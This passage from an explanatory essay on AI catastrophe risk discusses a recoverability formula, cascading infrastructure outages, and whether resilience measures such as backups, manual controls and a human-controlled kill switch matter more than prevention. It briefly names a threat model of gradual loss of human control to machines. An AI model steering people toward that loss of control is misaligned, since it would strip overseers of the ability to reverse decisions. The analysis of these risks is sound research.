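Q is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes if a catastrophe happens. If a catastrophe had a 1% chance and Q were 99%, the first part of the formula would be 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The last part covers a slow loss of control, in which people hand decisions to machines and eventually can't take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate any of these values. The formula is true by definition, so it can help organise an argument but can't show whether the risk is high or low.

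The same formula shows why Q alone is a poor measure of progress. Suppose that ten out of 1,000 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and that nine of the ten catastrophes are recoverable and one is permanent, so Q is 90%. A new safeguard prevents eight of the recoverable ones. One recoverable and one permanent catastrophe remain, so Q falls to 50% even though the safeguard made nothing worse.

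An outage could grow towards a catastrophe only if it damaged the means of recovery. For example, a power cut can disable phone networks, which makes it harder to direct repair crews and so prolongs the power cut. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a society can still have the equipment and the experts but be unable to get them where they are needed. An outage in many regions at once would be worse than a long one in a single region, because neighbouring regions would have no crews to spare.

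None of the five scenarios includes evidence for this stage. The tampered update and the shared model could plausibly cause severe disruption lasting days, since ordinary software already has. Going from days of disruption to permanent loss would require further steps, which are conjecture.

### Whether resilience matters more than prevention

If some failures are bound to happen, preparing for them may be better than trying to stop every one. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks and "must become central". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so society can't rely only on aligning models or keeping them from people who would misuse them.

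Their article announces a new research organisation and sets out its position, so it doesn't test the claim. The idea also predates the article. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argued that many approaches to AI risk focused on changing how developers build and release models, and proposed a repeating three-step process by which society could adapt.

Telecommunications offers some evidence that having several providers improves reliability. *Into the next generation of digital protection AI resiliency* (2025) attributes much of the improvement in network reliability to several networks replacing monopolies. It recommends standards for AI backup and recovery, and a human-controlled kill switch. The comparison with AI applies better to outages than to errors, because two language models are more likely than two phone networks to make the same mistake.

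It is unclear whether resilience is still neglected. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to help society become more resilient to AI, according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). A pledge of that size suggests that some people are paying attention, but it doesn't show that power companies are hiring more crews or buying spare equipment.

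Nagaraj and Lee reach nearly the opposite conclusion about irreversible harm. In their model, only measures taken beforehand reduce it.

The cases for prevention and resilience conflict less than they appear to, because most resilience measures also have to be in place before the failure. If a database is deleted, a backup means a delay instead of a permanent loss. Manual controls similarly limit the harm when a utility's software fails. Prevention matters more when the harm cannot be reversed, as when a generator burns out and no spare exists. For a market crash or a model outage, a good recovery plan may help more than another attempt to make the model perfect.

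Either approach faces the problem of who pays. Nagaraj and Lee's model predicts that organisations that can infect one another will spend too little on prevention, and that the shortfall will be larger when harm can spread further. Governments have been reluctant to fill such gaps, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* A utility that trains crews to run its substations by hand pays the full cost, while much of the benefit goes to the hospitals, phone companies and water plants that depend on its power.
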